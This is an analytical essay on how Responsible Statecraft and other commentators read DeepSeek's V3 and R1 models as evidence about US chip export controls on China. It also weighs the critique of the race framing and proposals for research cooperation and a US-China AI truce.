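# Responsible Statecraft on DeepSeek and the Limits of US Technology Containment of China

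## What did DeepSeek release, and what were US controls meant to prevent?

Responsible Statecraft is the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint and diplomacy. In early 2025 its writers discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models had come close to the best American ones despite more than two years of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They argued that technology containment (using export controls, investment limits and similar measures to hold back a rival's technical progress) was failing, and that treating AI as a race with China was harmful. Whether they were right depends partly on what officials wanted the controls to do and partly on what DeepSeek had built.

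Five founders, among them the historian Andrew Bacevich, started the Quincy Institute in 2019 with money from both the progressive George Soros and the libertarian Charles Koch. According to Boston University, Soros and Koch agreed on little except a less militaristic foreign policy. The institute advocates restraint, meaning that the United States should use force and coercion less, and diplomacy more. In its statement of principles, it asks the country to "seek to coexist with competitors" and rejects the pursuit of military supremacy everywhere and for all time. Responsible Statecraft describes its mission as challenging the consensus thinking that "has mired the country in endless conflict". It publishes outside contributors and reporters as well as staff, as the Quincy Institute's *About Us* explains, so an article in it need not be the institute's position. The principles are mainly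 about war and do not mention export controls, so a person could accept all of them and still want to keep advanced chips away from a rival's army. The magazine's writers on DeepSeek extended the case for restraint from armed force to economic pressure.

### The controls from October 2022 to January 2025

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks. Most of those chips come from one American company, Nvidia, which gives Washington its leverage. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the first big package for AI chips, which came on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain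 advanced chips, computers that contained them, or parts for a supercomputer. The package also covered equipment for factories that produce advanced chips, and the help that Americans could give such factories. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants above the technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial".

The restrictions on buying chips had a gap. They covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both total processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The fullest account of what happened next is *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report that generally defends the controls. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that exceeded only one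 limit. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses in its A100 chip to slow the interconnect without reducing processing power, and could legally sell the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100 for the Chinese market, required only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022.

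The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules on 17 October 2023 to close this gap. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that the new rules dropped interconnect speed as a test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its processing power relative to its size, which the bureau added to prevent further workarounds. The A800 and the H800 therefore needed licences. The rules also required a licence for sales to any firm, including those operating abroad, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China.

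The package of 2 December 2024 was aimed more at Chinese factories. The law firm Thompson Hine lists controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool, and high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on. The Commerce Department also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers, MeriTalk reported. The Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and new controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Neither of these two packages can have had much effect on the models DeepSeek released that winter, which the company says it trained on H800s.

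### What officials wanted from the controls

People debating whether the controls worked tend to conflate three aims: keeping China from using the technology for military purposes, maintaining an American lead, and stopping Chinese progress altogether.

Officials most often gave a military reason for the controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 release, Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of keeping "sensitive technologies with military applications" from China's military, intelligence and security services. The same release mentions weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. A year later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the tightened rules kept a "clear focus on military applications". On its face, a free chatbot is weak evidence about any of these concerns, in either direction. But Raimondo also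 referred to China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. An official who takes that policy seriously will regard every strong civilian model as a possible military asset and want controls that cover the whole country.

Keeping a lead is a broader goal, stated most clearly in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the first rules. Sullivan said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also pointed to the restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and over time degrade their battlefield capabilities. Because a lead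 is relative, the policy can succeed even if China advances quickly, provided that the United States advances faster or that China would otherwise have advanced faster still.

Officials came closest to making it a goal to stop Chinese progress in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gives the purpose as to "further impair" that capability, and Dorsey & Whitney's *Export Controls Aimed at China* (2024) reports that the bureau expressly meant to slow domestic Chinese production. Both aims fall short of stopping it. CSIS concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. A good Chinese model therefore refutes the idea that controls could halt Chinese AI, but officials had mostly not promised that. Such a model bears on the US lead only through the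 capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model with open weights, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text using 2,048 H800s, the chip that a gap in the 2022 rules had left unrestricted. The company found V3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests.

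Much of V3's efficiency comes from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them sit in small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of these for each token (8 out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025)). Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, which reduces computation accordingly. DeepSeek did not invent this design. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites Google's GShard in 2020 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

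Spreading experts over many chips means that data has to travel between the chips. V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers removed most of the waiting with a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends and receives another. They also limited each token to four of the cluster's eight-chip machines. CSIS, following the analyst Ben Thompson, takes these methods as strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, since such methods suit chips with restricted interconnects.

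The engineers also saved computing time by doing most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can ruin a training run of this size, so the engineers kept the sensitive parts of the model at higher precision and rescaled the numbers in small groups. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

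### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the figure that made the company famous, and the sum behind it is short. The main training run took 2,664,000 chip-hours, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5,576,000

DeepSeek recorded the GPU hours it used, but it assumed a rental price of two dollars an hour for each H800. The company ran the job on its own cluster and paid no rent. At three dollars an hour, the estimate for the same run would be about $8.4 million.

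In the same paragraph DeepSeek states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Ablations are trial runs that remove one component to see what it contributed. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, and one estimate that CSIS quotes puts the server spending of DeepSeek and its parent at $1.63 billion. CSIS also lists the tuning after the main run as an omission, but this is a mistake, since the total includes those 5,000 hours. During that tuning, V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case an early model in the R1 series. The total seems to omit the work of building that earlier model, since 5,000 hours look far too few to cover it.

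The $5.6 million figure is a fair estimate of what it would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do to repeat DeepSeek's last successful run, but it leaves out what DeepSeek spent to reach that point.

### R1 and the comparison with o1

The figure is also for V3, not R1, the model that caused the stir. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, a type OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the training added to V3 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price.

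Earlier attempts to improve reasoning had relied heavily on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek first tried doing without them. Its engineers took the base version of V3 and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. The method then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

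advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, then, ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones, but the scoring doesn't reward any particular way of reasoning. If all 16 attempts are correct or all 16 are wrong, the comparison gives no training signal.

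This experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, over 10,400 training steps. As it came to check and revise its work, its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model, V3, had already been trained on a good deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

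R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the engineers began with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. They then set it beside the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
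| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, %) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults, %) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 are level in mathematics and competitive programming. R1 is behind in science and in one of the two software tests, and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek ran its own model but took o1's scores from official reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China, so small differences mean little. The claim that R1 "matched o1" was reasonable for the tasks that reasoning models were built for, but too generous overall.

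DeepSeek replaced V3 with an updated version in March 2025 and R1 with another in May. Developers in several countries have since released much stronger systems than any of these.

### The reaction in January 2025

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion that day, according to CSIS. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the market's alarm to the suggestion that many of American AI companies' supposed advantages might not exist. If a good model needed so few chips, investors had reason to doubt the demand for them. The $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, and they had recovered most of the loss by the time CSIS published its longer report.

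President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into expanding its space programme. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) described "something of a panic", with many people calling on the government to ensure that the United States won the AI race with China.

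## Did DeepSeek show that containment was failing?

Critics of US policy saw DeepSeek's success as a sign that the chip controls themselves were not working. They argue that Washington restricted chips to keep China behind, but a Chinese company came close to the best American models anyway, and scarcity pushed Chinese engineers towards efficiency and Chinese suppliers. They conclude that the policy fails, or even backfires. It fails if China would have got just as far without it, and backfires if China got further because of it.

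Many commentators argued in early 2025 that DeepSeek showed containment was failing. John Villasenor made the case strongly in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with little compute were learning to use it better, and that overly broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for US leadership. On the day Villasenor's piece appeared, Milton Mueller complained in the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Disruption* (2025) that Washington was drifting towards "more walls, more barriers" when cheaper competitors might be good for the economy. Neither was writing for Responsible Statecraft, so their evidence should not be credited to the magazine.

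### How close DeepSeek came, and with which chips

The first step is sound if "behind" means behind the United States, since officials had mostly promised to stay ahead of China, not to halt its progress. The second is roughly right too. OpenAI released its first version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had by then announced a successor, o3, so R1 was close to the best model on sale but further behind the best in existence. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* concludes that the gap between the two countries was narrower than people had assumed. A lead of a few months seems a poor result for a policy meant to secure "as large of a lead as possible".

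Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek never lacked American chips. According to a white paper from the National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025), DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, amassed 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020, two years before the first rules. When the rules barred the A100 and the H100, DeepSeek acquired an "unknown but substantial" number of other chips. The old A100s would have been useful for experiments, but DeepSeek reports training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Gregory Allen, who wrote the longer CSIS report, told a House committee that H800 sales stayed legal for a year and put Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion.

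RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) bases its argument on such gaps, citing smuggling and chips that matched American performance despite the October 2022 rules, and concludes that the United States needs "smarter export controls". The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) likewise calls it shortsighted to treat DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that controls are futile.

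This reply works against the claim that DeepSeek tested a strict chip embargo, because China wasn't under one when DeepSeek could buy H800s, but it is a weaker defence of the policy the government actually ran. After people inside the government understood the H800 problem, fixing it took another ten months. A critic can fairly say that slow rule-making is part of the policy, and that chip designers will keep making chips that stay under any threshold. Allen defends controls, but even he saw "some merit" in the claim that they had failed. RAND's answer is to fix the rules. Whether the government can do that faster than companies get round them is an administrative question, and DeepSeek is only one case to judge by.

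Defenders also argue that the controls take time to have an effect. Controls on sales stop a country from adding to its stock of chips, but the chips it already has keep working. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after the H800 ban. On this view, Chinese companies should feel the ban more as their chips age and American companies install newer ones. This argument was reasonable in January 2025, but defenders need to say roughly when the shortage should start to show and what it should affect, because a delay with no stated length would excuse any Chinese success.

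### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

The third step is a causal claim, and some good evidence supports it. DeepSeek's workarounds for slow interconnects make most sense on the restricted chips it had. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, quotes John Bansemer and Kyle Miller in *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model*. They write that the controls appear to have forced DeepSeek into optimisations such as memory management and the use of synthetic data, and that the constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* similarly reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, decided to work on new model structures because advanced chips were hard to get in China.

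According to CSET's *Does China's DeepSeek Mean U.S. AI Is Sunk*, Jack Corrigan and Sam Bresnick drew the broader lesson that Washington can restrict China's access to hardware but not its inventiveness. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the restrictions led to the inventions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued that DeepSeek's results fitted the normal fall in the cost of training. Even AI companies that can buy any chip they like pay for compute and want to use less of it. If he is right, the fair comparison is with what an American company could have trained for the same money in late 2024, not with what it had spent on an earlier model. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given standard falls by three-quarters each year. Matching a model that cost $40 million to train would then cost $10 million a year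 later, even without a chip shortage.

If Amodei is right, the claim that the controls backfired loses most of its support, but the claim that they failed does not. A Chinese company was still keeping to the general trend in costs two years into a policy designed to push it off that trend, which reflects badly on the policy.

The evidence on cost is similarly mixed. The $5.6 million covers one successful run, and the estimate of $1.63 billion for servers at DeepSeek and its parent is about 290 times as large. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the servers can do many runs over several years. Still, the larger one makes it hard to present DeepSeek as a low-budget operation that became inventive because hardware was scarce. But it also implies that a great deal of hardware reached a single Chinese group, so someone who argues that DeepSeek secretly had plenty of chips can't also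 cite it as an example of controls keeping chips out.

DeepSeek may also have relied on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its chatbot by repeatedly querying OpenAI's models, and the National Security Data and Policy Institute counts distillation among the four foundations of DeepSeek's success. Distillation avoids some of the computing that went into producing the stronger model, so to the extent that DeepSeek used it, scarcity explains less of the company's efficiency. Distillation is also a problem for defenders of chip controls, because restricting hardware sales doesn't stop a customer in another country from querying a chatbot.

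Liang called the bans on advanced chips DeepSeek's main problem. David Feith, in *AI American Dream*, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have publicly described limited access to such chips as the major constraint on their ambitions. Defenders of the controls rely heavily on these statements, with some reason. Few people were better placed than Liang to compare what DeepSeek had done with what it could have done with more hardware. But Liang also had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, and a company can learn from a shortage while suffering from it. His complaint is therefore good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, but weak evidence of how large a lead they preserved.

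The part of the third step about Chinese suppliers had the least support in early 2025. DeepSeek had trained its famous models on Nvidia chips, and Tim Fist told the House science committee in April that this dependence gave the United States leverage. In a July 2024 interview quoted by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, Liang said that domestic chip development had "stalled" because it lacked support from technology communities and so couldn't draw on the latest information. China also wanted self-reliance before the controls began. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* recounts that Beijing published its first national AI strategy in 2017, aiming to become a major world centre of AI innovation. The controls could plausibly backfire over a decade by strengthening that ambition and giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia,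 but DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 are not evidence of this.

### What efficiency does to a lead in compute

Many people took DeepSeek's efficiency to mean that chips mattered less. Amodei disagreed in a post summarised in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025). He argued that developers everywhere need more and more hardware to progress, so limiting the flow of chips to China could give the United States an edge. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion, Sam Winter-Levy answered "Almost certainly not" when the interviewer asked whether export controls had stopped mattering. Another participant had argued that lower costs could lead people to use AI more, so the world would still need vast computing power. CSIS's commentary on R1 favours rethinking the controls, but says they would "surely limit" how far the Chinese industry could scale, because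 generating text and images for users takes compute, as training does.

An example with invented numbers helps to separate these claims. Call a country's effective compute the number of its chips multiplied by how much useful work its engineers get from each one:

lead = (US chips × US efficiency) ÷ (Chinese chips × Chinese efficiency)

Suppose the United States has ten units of chips and China has one, and someone finds a method that makes every chip five times as productive.

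| Illustrative case | US effective compute | Chinese effective compute | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 10 | 1 | tenfold |
| Both sides adopt it | 50 | 5 | tenfold |
| Only the Chinese side has it | 10 | 5 | twofold |

If both sides adopt the method, the proportional lead doesn't change. If only the Chinese side has it, most of the advantage disappears. The effect therefore depends largely on whether American companies could copy DeepSeek. DeepSeek published its model weights and detailed accounts of its methods, so the real situation is closer to the second row than the third.

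American companies may not have gained a full fivefold improvement from copying DeepSeek, however. Some of DeepSeek's engineering made up for slow interconnects, which are less of a problem for a company whose chips communicate at full speed. Savings of this sort offset losses that the controls caused. They leave the US with a smaller lead than officials had hoped for, but they don't give China an advantage it would have lacked without the controls.

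Officials also cared about more than a proportional lead. Suppose that some military application needs four units of effective compute. China can't build it in the first row of the table but can in the other two, whatever the US does. An official who wants to stay ahead can be fairly relaxed about an efficiency gain that everybody shares, but one who wants to keep a particular capability out of Chinese hands has to worry, because a fixed limit on chips gives less protection every year. Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek seems to come from people answering one of these concerns with evidence about the other.

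### What one release can show

The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) describes DeepSeek as embodying the paradox that export controls can succeed and still fail to achieve the ultimate strategic goal. The two results are compatible because they are judged by different standards. The controls succeed in a narrow sense if Chinese companies end up with fewer or worse chips than they wanted, and the slowed H800 and Liang's complaints suggest that they did. The strategic goal was a durable American lead, which the US could fail to secure even if it administered the controls perfectly.

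To say how far the controls missed it, one would have to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Nobody can observe that. The invented numbers show how much hangs on it. Say that under the controls the United States ends up with ten units of effective compute and China with five, the five being one unit of chips used five times as well. At least three histories lead to that result:

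- Without controls, China would have had five units of chips and no new method, so also five units of effective compute. The controls made no difference to the lead.
- Without controls, China would have had five units of chips and its engineers would have found the method anyway, for an effective total of 25. The controls turned a Chinese lead into an American one.
- Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought only three units of chips and felt no pressure to economise. The controls raised their effective compute from three to five, and backfired.

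We can't tell from R1 alone whether the export controls were failing, so it gives neither their critics nor their defenders much reason to change their minds. A strong Chinese model in January 2025 is about what one would expect if the controls were useless, but also if they worked as their defenders say, since DeepSeek could buy H800s until late 2023 and trained engineers and published research were never in short supply.

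Some supporters of containment seem to have believed that restricting chips would by itself keep Chinese companies well away from the frontier. That claim is so strong that a single counterexample, R1, counts heavily against it. Developments over several years are better evidence about the weaker claim that the controls slow China down by a useful amount. CSIS points to two: whether the United States can stop smuggling, and how many good AI chips China can make for itself. The second depends largely on Huawei, which designs the chips, and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that produces them.

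## Why did the writers reject the race framing, and what did they propose?

The race framing presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. Someone can think this framing is a mistake and still believe that the chip controls slowed China down. Critics object mainly to what the framing leads the two governments to do.

Denis Simon, a nonresident fellow of the Quincy Institute, made an early version of the case in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. His later papers appeared under the institute's name, so neither they nor the China Daily article should be credited to Responsible Statecraft. In *DeepSeek a wake-up call for global AI industry*, Simon (2025) called the adversarial framing "limiting and, frankly, outdated" and denied that any single country would win or lose the AI revolution. He wanted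 Washington to stop trying to stifle Chinese AI and to work with China on ethics, safety, bias and climate impact. He also praised DeepSeek for releasing much of its technology openly and urged American developers to learn from its efficiency.

Simon doesn't say which restrictions the United States should lift or what it should ask for in return. He also mistakenly gives V3's $5.6 million cost as R1's. A Chinese state newspaper had an obvious reason to print an American's case against American restrictions, though that doesn't make the case wrong. Simon also advises the United States on what to do if it "really wants to stay ahead", so he seems to object less to the goal of staying ahead than to how the United States pursues it.

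### How rivalry feeds itself

A security dilemma arises when one country's precautions alarm another, which then takes its own, leaving both less safe. Simon and Wagner (2025), in the Quincy paper *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, describe something close to this in research. American visa restrictions, FBI investigations of Chinese scientists and talk of espionage created suspicion. Many Chinese researchers now see working with Americans as a risk to their careers, and some groups choose to avoid it. Since 2018, more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have gone there, and they strengthen China in the fields where Washington most wants to hold it back, including semiconductors and AI. The pandemic and better jobs at home probably explain some of these returns. But if American precautions send trained engineers to China, that loss should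 be weighed against any secrets the precautions protect.

Goldstein and Salib worry that the US or China might choose war now over war later if it expects the other to gain a decisive advantage from AI.

Some critics also point to who benefits from the race story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the largest technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Marc Andreessen, who called R1 a Sputnik moment, wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". An investor who wants light regulation has a motive to say this. But a warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it, so the lobbying is only a reason to check the claim.

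Others doubt that the two countries are running the same race. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Gregory Kulacki (2025) questions the story that both are rushing towards a superintelligence whose owner will dominate the world. If he is right, it is hard to say what winning would mean, since one country could have the most capable model while the other got more use out of AI in its factories. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) complain that preoccupation with who is ahead leaves basic questions unasked.

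### The fall in joint research

Simon and Wagner offer the most data on the harm rivalry has already done. They cite National Science Foundation figures showing that papers with both American and Chinese authors fell 18%, from a peak of about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 by 2022. Between 2017 and 2024, American scientists' joint papers with the European Union grew by 21% and those with India nearly doubled, so they weren't withdrawing from foreign partners in general. Over a decade, US–Chinese work on advanced neural network applications fell by 54%, while joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78%.

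Simon and Wagner interpret this as a deliberate narrowing in sensitive fields, but that explanation fits only part of the data. Joint work fell by about 46% in both water treatment and urban transport, and neither field obviously involves military secrets. Simon and Wagner suggest that China's industrial policy also influenced what Chinese researchers chose to work on.

The timing raises another doubt. The decline began around the time of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that started in 2018. But papers take years to appear, as the authors point out, so a peak in 2017 must partly reflect choices scientists made before the campaign. Chinese science had also come to need foreign partners less. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to under 18% in 2023.

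Whatever caused the decline, Simon and Wagner argue that it hurts the United States more than it slows China. Chinese scientists can still read open American publications, while Americans lose the early look at Chinese work that joint projects gave them. DeepSeek doesn't illustrate this loss well because it made its work public, but Americans can't count on every Chinese laboratory to do the same.

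Simon (2026) similarly argues that American research depends on attracting foreign talent, so restrictions may weaken it more than they weaken China. Simon and Wagner cite a 2020 US patent office analysis that found a Chinese-born co-author on nearly one in five American patents in AI and biomedicine.

### "Smart openness"

Simon and Wagner propose "smart openness", which builds on the US–China Science and Technology Agreement that the two governments first signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024. The renewed agreement requires reciprocal access to facilities and data, sets rules for sharing data, and commits both sides to a binding way of settling disputes. It formally covers only cooperation between the governments, but Simon and Wagner want universities and laboratories to adopt similar rules.

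Under their plan, each project agreement would specify Americans' access in China in measurable terms, such as days on site, hours on an instrument or the size of a dataset. If the Chinese side refused reciprocal access, the project would not go ahead. Before starting work, researchers would enter each collaboration in a secure American database, listing the people, funding, expected results and level of risk. Agencies could then compare the entries with grant records and export-control lists. Partners would choose a standard intellectual property agreement at the outset, and a panel of American, Chinese and neutral experts would settle disputes.

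The authors also sort research into three lists, with these provisional examples:

| List | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No collaboration | Hypersonics, advanced cryptography, cutting-edge chip design and lithography |
| Amber | Extra safeguards | AI methods with possible military uses, certain autonomous systems, advanced composites |
| Green | Generally suitable | Many biomedical fields, seismology, hydrology, climate observation |

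Simon and Wagner's plan differs greatly from the China Daily article. They would ban joint work on advanced chips, and they count export controls among the things that deserve vigilance. They want precise limits rather than blanket ones. Because the plan covers research and not trade, it doesn't settle whether Nvidia should sell chips to Chinese companies. The plan is least definite about AI. Almost any strong general-purpose model has possible military uses, so a cautious official could put most of the field on the amber list and then demand safeguards that amount to a ban.

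The follow-up work is mostly about how to carry out the plan. The Quincy Institute's *Community guidelines for smart openness in US research collaboration* asks professional societies, research security officers and government liaisons to discuss a shared classification, so that scientists could monitor themselves instead of relying on vague federal advice. Another Quincy Institute brief adds proposals for a larger American role in international standards bodies and lasting research partnerships in developing countries. Simon has become more guarded. Writing again in China Daily in May 2026, he accepted that competition might last for years and argued only that a complete scientific divorce was "neither realistic nor desirable".

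### Why a close race might favour a truce

Goldstein and Salib, who wrote in Lawfare and have no connection with Responsible Statecraft, make a different argument. They grant for the sake of argument that whichever of the US and China first builds highly capable AI might dominate the other, perhaps permanently, but they argue that this is a reason to stop racing if the two countries are close in AI development.

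Their analogy is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, may sensibly run. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can. A simple formula captures the reasoning. Let p be the chance of winning, W the gain from winning and L the loss from losing, both measured against the status quo that a truce would preserve:

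value of racing = p × W − (1 − p) × L

A truce is worth zero on this scale, so racing is better only if p is greater than L ÷ (W + L). Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 50 and losing is worth −500. The runner then needs a 91% chance of winning. At 95% the race is worth +22.5, and at even odds it is worth −225. If winning and losing matter equally, the required chance falls to 50%, and two evenly matched runners have reason to stop only if they dislike risk.

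The AI race has no finishing line, and a bigger lead may bring bigger benefits. Goldstein and Salib reply that evenly matched rivals still have reason for restraint. If each further step ahead is worth more than the last, the first steps are worth the least, and the rival can cancel them by spending as much. This part of their argument is weaker, because a government that expects later steps to be enormously valuable may pay for the early ones to reach them, especially if it doubts that its rival can keep up.

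Goldstein and Salib's argument for a truce also gives a country with a large lead a reason to keep racing, and they themselves doubted that China had caught up. An American official who believed that the controls preserved a wide lead could accept their logic and still reject a truce. Their argument therefore depends on the size of the capability gap, unlike Simon and Wagner's argument for research ties.

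Goldstein and Salib's proposal is much bolder than smart openness. The two governments would create a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and would share control and tax revenue equally. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier so that both countries received the most powerful systems at the same time. Goldstein and Salib leave many details open, including how to keep the best researchers and chips from going to national projects.

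### Cheating, bad faith and a Chinese lead

A truce is dangerous if one side can break it in secret. Suppose, in the example above, that a country is certain to lose if it keeps its word while the other cheats. At even odds, a truce is still better than racing as long as the chance of cheating is below 45%. But if winning and losing matter equally, any chance of cheating makes the truce worse than racing for a country that is indifferent to risk. So people who disagree about verification may actually disagree about how bad it would be to lose.

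Goldstein and Salib expect the most powerful systems to need large industrial sites that are hard to hide, and they think inspectors need to watch only the best models. They cite New START, a nuclear treaty under which the United States and Russia accepted verification, and concede that its mechanisms broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. DeepSeek's efficiency makes verification harder, because a site with 2,048 chips is easier to conceal than one with a hundred thousand. They answer that a company that can do so much with a small cluster could do far more with a large one, so the most powerful systems would still be hard to hide. That seems right as long as more compute keeps producing better models, but watching only the best models gives no protection against a smaller one that is good enough for a particular weapon.

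Many people reject cooperation before they consider verification. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Some of the people who defended American strategy to him this way first said that they were not experts on China. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues, however, that the United States can benefit from making AI safer without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own work. For example, a warning about a dangerous malfunction is useful even when it comes from a rival.

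Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, takes a similar position. He thinks a full treaty is too ambitious while the two governments can't agree on which risks are most serious, but he thinks doing nothing is worse. An AI model that helped terrorists would threaten both countries, whether it came from a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

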